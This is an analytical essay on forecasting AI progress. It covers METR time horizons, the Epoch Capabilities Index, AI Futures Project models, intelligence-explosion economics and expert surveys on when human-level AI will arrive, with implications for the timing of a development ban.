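Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and a 99% chance on tasks 1/99 as long.

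A model can succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unsupervised. When AI systems succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

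### How fast horizons have grown

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR (2026) gives doubling times for both sets:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set | Yearly growth, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

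The larger task set has no results for models from before 2023, so METR used its old results for them. The change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and cut one version of GPT-4's by 57%, so the growth rate depends partly on which tasks METR includes. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, but the correction changed the trend little. A dashboard that Dror Poleg built from METR's results file gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the full period and 129 since 2023.

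The 89-day doubling time may be too short to extrapolate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model's time horizon therefore grows from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

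Part of the growth since 2024 came from this easy stretch. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, doubling every 2.6 months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months after that, a doubling every 3.7 months. Two pairs of models are little evidence, but a doubling time of about four months seems a better guide to recent progress on long tasks than 89 days.

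METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its larger task set. The set includes only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just 5 of those. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to half, and small changes in the data shift the fitted curve substantially. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, which measured well below the 16-hour limit, the 95% confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

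METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

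### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines a model's scores on at least four benchmarks from a pool of more than three dozen. It doesn't depend on timing people. Epoch AI introduced it because leading models kept reaching the top of individual benchmarks, which could then no longer separate them.

The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. The index therefore supports METR's finding that progress sped up around 2024, without relying on METR's few long tasks. However, it is unclear what a one-point gain means for the work AI can do. If horizons double every four months, one doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points, but no ECI score marks human-level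 AI. Most benchmarks also consist of problems with checkable answers, so the ECI and METR's horizons could exaggerate progress in the same way.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

If Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, about 5.3 hours, when Anthropic released it in November 2025, the horizon would have to become 31 times as long to reach a full-time month of work, about 167 hours. That takes log₂(31), or about 5, doublings. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's confidence interval.

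| Horizon in November 2025 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 minutes | 5.9 | late 2027 | spring 2029 |
| 320 minutes | 5.0 | summer 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 729 minutes | 3.8 | early 2027 | early 2028 |

With the middle estimate, lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date by fifteen months. A twofold error in the starting horizon shifts it by only four to seven months.

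A model that reaches this mark would still fail half of its month-long tasks. If the b in METR's formula is 1, an 80% success rate would take two more doublings and arrive in spring 2028 or at the end of 2029. A 99% success rate would take 6.6 doublings from the same mark and arrive in autumn 2029 or summer 2032. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher rates, but it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks.

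The tasks are also better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and a program that scores each result. The people METR timed had never seen the project before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than an experienced colleague would. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

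METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons across fields, and METR expects the range across all economically valuable tasks to cover several orders of magnitude. AI could have a month-long horizon in software but a horizon of hours or minutes in other fields.

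Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations like the one above already fail inside AI companies. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks AI could handle in OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. This is a serious objection, because such work is closer to what forecasters care about than any benchmark. But the data cover only a few months, and employees may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

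### What could slow the trend

The first limit on growth in training compute may be the length of training runs. Runs have been getting 1.4× longer each year, and Epoch AI estimates that they will reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer does better to start later with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×, and closing a 1,000-fold gap would take 5.4 years instead of 4.3.

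Existing and planned data centres can support the trend for a while. If all of Colossus 2's chips were used for a single nine-month training run at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 28 times as much as Grok 4's training. If training compute grows 5× a year from Grok 4's release, it reaches that amount in mid-2027. The same calculation for Hyperion gives 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the trend reaches in early 2028. A nine-month run started there in January 2028 would therefore finish too late to keep up with the trend. Developers would then need larger sites or a way to spread single runs across several sites.

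In a 2024 study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. Training compute would reach that level in early 2029 if it grows 5× a year, or in early 2030 if it grows 3.6× a year. On its dashboard, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI still describes the growth in compute and costs as likely to continue through 2030.

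The leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows, because they still use only part of that supply and can take a larger share. Epoch AI expects this to stop being possible within a few years. For example, if a company's largest training run uses 5% of all AI chips and runs can't get any longer, increasing the run's compute 5× a year while chip supply grows 2.5× would double the company's share every year. The run would need every AI chip in the world after 4.3 years.

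Money could run out sooner. If training costs keep growing 3.5× a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $150 billion in four years. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so producing chips much faster would require what Epoch AI calls dramatic economic changes. Companies can keep raising this money only if revenue keeps up or investors still expect that it will.

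The supply of training data is harder to assess. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. They can also train on text that models generate, and on problems with checkable answers, which works well for mathematics and code. It is less clear what would supply enough data for work that needs judgement.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, because some of the recent gains came from methods that took little compute to expand at first. Reasoning models learn partly by trial and error on checkable problems, which initially used a small share of training compute. A developer that spends 1% of its training compute this way can multiply that part by 99 while only doubling the total. Another tenfold increase in that part multiplies the total by 5.5. Letting models reason for longer also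 increases the compute needed for every answer. If Ord is right, part of the ECI's growth of 14 points a year came from a one-time boost.

Evidence from inside one company points the other way, at least for the next year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research, and saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. But they had little confidence in that last conclusion, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence they considered most useful.

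### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses these trends to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. The central one is the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later one is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

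AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts by extending METR's trend to a horizon that the forecasters guess would be enough for an Automated Coder. It then adjusts the resulting date for slower growth in compute and for AI's help with research. It also allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

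This method depends heavily on judgement. In April 2026 Kokotajlo reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The new dates also reflected METR's larger task set and a faster estimated doubling time.

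By August the group was dissatisfied with time horizons and gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. AI Futures Project explains a simple version of the forecast in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2×, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20×. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

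The weak point is the measurement of how much AI speeds up work today. Estimates from surveys of Anthropic's employees rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, while a METR study of programmers found a speedup of only 1.04× to 1.2×, which METR itself thought was too low. Starting from 1.2× instead of 2× would move the simple forecast's predicted date back by about a year. METR also gives little weight to quick staff polls. It treated one at Anthropic in October, in which some employees guessed that AI made them up to 12 times faster, as very weak evidence. One commenter on the August update made the more basic objection that a large speedup for human engineers doesn't show that AI can work without them. Someone replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speedup indicates how much human work remains.

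In the full model, the doubling time can shrink as AI automates more coding. According to figures that a reader copied from the AI Futures Project website, the uplift version gave a median of October 2027 for the Automated Coder, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and 90% by May 2031. A third version extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Revenue is an indirect measure of ability because it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company devotes to customers.

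All three versions give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for each version and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their forecasts have also changed a lot. Improvements to the model in December 2025 moved the date for full coding automation three to five years later, a bigger change than any new evidence had caused, and the April update then moved it about eighteen months earlier.

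The group also compares events with *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. By August 2026 it judged that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

The August medians were slightly earlier than those of April, and AI Futures Project had published no further update by late November. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, give his median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Since August, all these forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for government intervention to slow it down.

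## From human-level to superhuman AI

How soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI determines how early a ban would have to take effect.

### The early arguments

The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument that the step from human-level to superhuman AI would be short. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

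Good's machine already meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so the argument is about what happens after superintelligence arrives and doesn't show how quickly it would follow human-level AI. It also leaves out how much work each improvement would take. If each one is much harder than the last, progress could slow down.

Bostrom gave four reasons to expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI: AIs would help build better AIs, their hardware would get faster, they could copy skills from one another, and investors would put in more money.

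The hardware argument works even if nobody improves the software. Suppose an AI thinks at human speed and its hardware doubles in speed every 18 months. After three years it thinks four times as fast as a person, and after six years sixteen times as fast, so it does a year's thinking in 23 days. After fifteen years it does so in less than nine hours. This is only "weak" superintelligence, because the AI would reach its conclusions sooner but still couldn't solve problems beyond human understanding. Strong superintelligence would also require a better mind. Computers also now gain much of their power from working in parallel, so new hardware may make it easier to run more copies of an AI than to run one copy faster.

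Developers already train a language model once and then run as many copies as their chips allow, whereas every human expert has to learn their subject from the beginning. Copying only spreads abilities that some AI already has, but Bostrom thought it might also be possible to combine the best parts of several AIs, depending on how they are built.

His point about investment may matter less than he expected, because much of the increase in investment has come before human-level AI, leaving less room for a sudden rise later. The case for a short step from human-level to superhuman AI therefore depends mainly on AIs improving AIs.

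### The return on research

Economists have modelled this feedback. Researchers improve AI software using two inputs, labour and compute for experiments. Once AI can do the research, better software also increases the supply of labour. If a model needs half as much compute to do the same work, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas also get harder to find. For example, developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and must then look for another improvement.

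The return parameter, r, shows which force is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling total research quadruples software efficiency and therefore the AI workforce. If r is 0.5, total research must quadruple just to double efficiency and the workforce.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, no effort is duplicated, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

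| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 16 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. When r is above one, growth accelerates without any more chips or human researchers. At r = 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so it must fail at some point. But it could hold long enough to matter.

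Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several published estimates. The central estimate is 0.83 for chess programs, while Ho and Whitfill's is 1.89 for language models. Davidson and Houlden, using data on computer vision, put r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows how much depends on where r falls in that range.

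### Why more copies may not be enough

The basic model treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much work AI does per unit of compute, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can do. Each has its own return, and progress accelerates indefinitely only if both returns exceed one. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while if only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers have to cover more and more tasks.

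Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizons. The human completion times of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research that still needs people. After removing the horizon growth that came from extra compute, Tadepalli gets a capability return of 3.45, well above one. The efficiency return is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5× a year while staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4×.

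Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence, and both returns exceeded one in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. Explosions occurred in 0% of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Two of the estimates behind this rate are 3.2× and 1.1× a year.

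The model also treats an AI's superhuman skill at choosing what to research only as a gain in efficiency. It assumes that some tasks always require people, so it cannot represent fully automated research.

### Whether scarce compute would stop the process

Davidson, in work with Daniel Eth and with Houlden, starts from fully automated research and asks whether r is high enough. A common objection is that experiments would become the bottleneck, because AI researchers still need compute to test their ideas. A laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips could run no more experiments of a given size. Defenders reply that the extra researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

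Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how AI companies had responded to prices to see whether compute and researchers can replace each other. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if they can, companies should have greatly increased their compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu measured this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Labour can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above one, but if it is below one, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers join, and Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion implausible.

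One study used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A simple model gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, meaning labour could readily replace compute. A second model accounted for experiments having to grow as leading models grow, by counting how many nearly full-size experiments a company could run. The elasticity fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

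The data are too weak to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant and could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The first estimate is fragile too. It fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

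Small experiments are the most plausible way around the bottleneck. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed reduction in test size raises the limit on experiments only once. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to get better and better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. This is harder because a large share of past efficiency gains appeared only at larger scales. Small tests could miss such gains, and developers would need more compute to use them.

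However, compute may not stay fixed for long, because revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. This could accelerate growth even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone, but the acceleration would be slower because companies must build factories, power supplies and data centres.

### The evidence of 2026

The most direct attempt to measure the feedback is Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask how much a better model raises research productivity and how much that research improves the next model. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

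**return on research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency growth > 1**

They set the return on research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5 in Epoch AI's data, counting each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency as one unit of growth. The condition therefore holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

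Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think even 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate the benefit and labour is only one input to research.

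This conclusion is uncertain because the return on research depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use a rate of 3× a year, estimated in 2024. With Epoch AI's more recent best guess of 10× and everything else unchanged, the return rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9%. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. In the surveys that the AI Futures Project cites, the figure rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, during which the index would normally gain about eight points. That is around 15% a point, though such surveys are poor evidence. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than before, the return on research is falling unless progress speeds up in proportion.

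AI companies publish other measures of automated research, but each covers only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. In companies' own tests on well-defined optimisation problems, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging.

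Anthropic's broadest measure divides its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted by the staff time each takes. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has not published the list of tasks or the individual scores, so outsiders cannot check the result. The percentage also doesn't measure how much the work improved the next model.

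Independent evidence is more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which AI-generated research ideas compared well with human ones. Trehan and Chopra had AI attempt four research projects on its own and found weaknesses in how it judged what was worth doing and in how it carried out the work. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their productivity gain from AI at 1.4× to 2×, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff.

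None of this rules out a temporary burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI may speed up only some parts of development. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI cannot improve, making the other half free only doubles overall efficiency. Progress could also accelerate only in work with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics. An AI that improved only at these would not be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

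### When a ban would have to take effect

If AI could go from human level to superintelligence quickly, a law must stop development before AI reaches human level. The table of returns helps estimate how much time would be available. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence needs software 1,000 times as efficient as the first AI able to take over research. If the first doubling of efficiency took three months instead of a year, the full improvement would take ten months at r = 2 and two and a half years at r = 1. Few legislatures could write a law and build an inspectorate in ten months. At r = 0.5, the same improvement would take more than 250 years, and governments could wait to see what human-level AI was like before deciding whether to stop development.

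The dispute over compute also affects what the law should restrict. Freezing the number of chips after AI has taken over research could still stop progress if experiments are the bottleneck, but not if labour can replace compute. Tadepalli suggests slowing improvements in efficiency, because in the model a reduction of about 6% in the efficiency return would prevent an explosion. That figure applies to the central estimate of the return; at the top of Tadepalli's range, 2.52, the reduction would have to be about 60%.

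Bostrom saw no natural stopping point on the way to superintelligence, so legislators would have to choose one. A law that allowed human-level AI but banned anything beyond it would depend on regulators noticing early that AI progress was accelerating. To do that, they would need to know how fast algorithms are improving inside AI companies, how the companies divide their spending between staff and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Cunningham and colleagues name these as the biggest unknowns and ask AI companies to publish the data.

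## What experts and forecasters expect

The forecasts described so far depend on an estimate of how much compute AI needs or how fast its abilities are growing. Another approach is to ask people who know the field when they expect human-level AI. Their answers can reflect anything they think matters, such as missing ideas or a shortage of money, so surveys are a check on these forecasts that doesn't depend on any one compute model.

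Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues. It mainly asks them when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than human-level AI because it includes physical work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming that science continued without disruption. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The 50% date had moved to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

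The table also includes a 2012–13 survey from Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a 2019 survey from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and the panel from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments.

| When | Who answered | What they dated | 50% date |
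|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | several groups of AI experts | machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | high-level machine intelligence | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 AI researchers | human-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | high-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | high-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
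| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | high-level machine intelligence | 2042 |
| April–May 2026 | AI experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |

(AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the Institute defines in its own way.)

The date researchers forecast in AI Impacts' surveys moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. Thirteen years of that shift occurred between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were fourteen months apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that interval, and researchers may have been reacting more to this one very visible product than to the growth in compute, which had been fast for a decade.

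### Why the answers differ

The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. AI Impacts asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the 2024 survey. The 2024 date was 56 years after the one for high-level machine intelligence, when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. But occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asks whether respondents really expect the world to have such machines and carry on as normal for generations.

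AI Impacts doesn't know what causes the gap. The people it asked about full automation had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made them think of specific obstacles. Adamczewski (2024) combined the answers to both questions in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range probably summarizes the 2023 survey more fairly than 2047 alone.

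Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and others gave the chance of it by certain years. Asking for the chance by certain years tends to produce later dates. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each of the 1,714 answers and averaged the curves. The published date of 2047 is the year the average curve reaches 50%, so it isn't the typical researcher's guess.

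The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is demanding, although it excludes physical work. The system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The Institute's dates are also conditional, in this case on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happened, a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 if the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. Both results are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. Using the overall 50% date, the experts' forecast is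 about fifteen years later than the AI Impacts figure, rather than eight.

The question asked panelists when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after it is built. Answers to such questions are easy to misreport. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios for AI progress, and at first presented the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. It corrected the report after readers objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. A panelist who is 90% sure of moderate progress might expect nearly everyone to choose that scenario, or might expect a quarter of the panel to judge the same events differently.

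The survey results also depend on who responds. AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% of recipients replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. Those researchers see new models first, and many expect faster progress. The answers also predate every model released in 2025 and 2026.

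A small poll in early October 2026 gave much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, including people who had published only preprints. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much less demanding standard than beating professionals in every field. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed.

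Experts also disagree widely when they answer the same question, and a single median forecast shows neither this disagreement nor each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that these two sources each accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts.

### Forecasters' estimates in Cotra's model

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people, about half of them superforecasters, made predictions about catastrophic risks. Some questions covered chip prices, spending on training and algorithmic progress, which are inputs to Cotra's compute model, so the survey can be compared directly with the model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and kept Cotra's estimates of how much compute transformative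 AI needs.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years (2 at first) | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

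With these inputs, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090, and the chance of it arriving by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. Given the uncertainty in the superforecasters' medians, the median date could be anywhere from about 2065 to after 2100. Slower growth in spending made the most difference, followed by slower price falls.

The superforecasters' inputs have so far produced estimates that are much too low. Multiplying their FLOP per dollar by their cost for the largest training run gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2024, or about 3.2 × 10²⁵ for 2025 at their own growth rates. Grok 4 used sixteen times as much as the 2025 figure. Cotra's figures were closer but too high, implying 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2025, nearly eight times Grok 4's total. The superforecasters' doubling time for spending implies that the largest run will cost only about $300 million in 2050. At the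 3.5× annual growth that Epoch AI has measured, costs would rise from $35 million to $300 million in under two years.

The forecasters answered slightly different questions from Cotra's. For example, they predicted the retail price of a chip, while she allowed for the discounts that large companies get. They also predicted algorithmic progress on a single image-recognition test, a narrower target than hers.

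The Institute defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of this by 2070, but when the Institute asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. They did not give a median year, but in a separate question the median chance of such growth by 2100 was 3%, so most of them evidently did not expect it this century.

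Part of the difference is about economics. The same group gave a 13% chance that AGI, defined mainly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, would arrive by 2070. Many of them apparently thought AI could replace workers without making the economy grow that fast. But 13% is well below 35%, so they also seem to have doubted that enough compute would lead to AGI, or thought AGI would take more compute than Cotra estimated.

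Their direct answers should not carry much weight, though, because they conflict. The median chance of 15% growth was lower by 2100 than by 2070, which is impossible for one person's probabilities, though not for a group's medians. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was at least 50% likely, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. People who had thought hard about such distant dates would probably have given more consistent answers.

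Superforecasters have since come to see AGI as much more likely. The 2026 panel's medians imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, compared with 13% by 2070 in the 2022 tournament. The two groups differ, and the 2026 definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole change.

### How past forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score the long-range forecasts, but the same groups also answered shorter-range questions, some of which can be scored. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had put the chance of this at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. A few unlikely things will happen in a tournament with 172 questions, so one miss is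 weak evidence of a general problem. But the forecasts of training costs and chip prices were also too cautious, and the actual figures had passed both by 2023.

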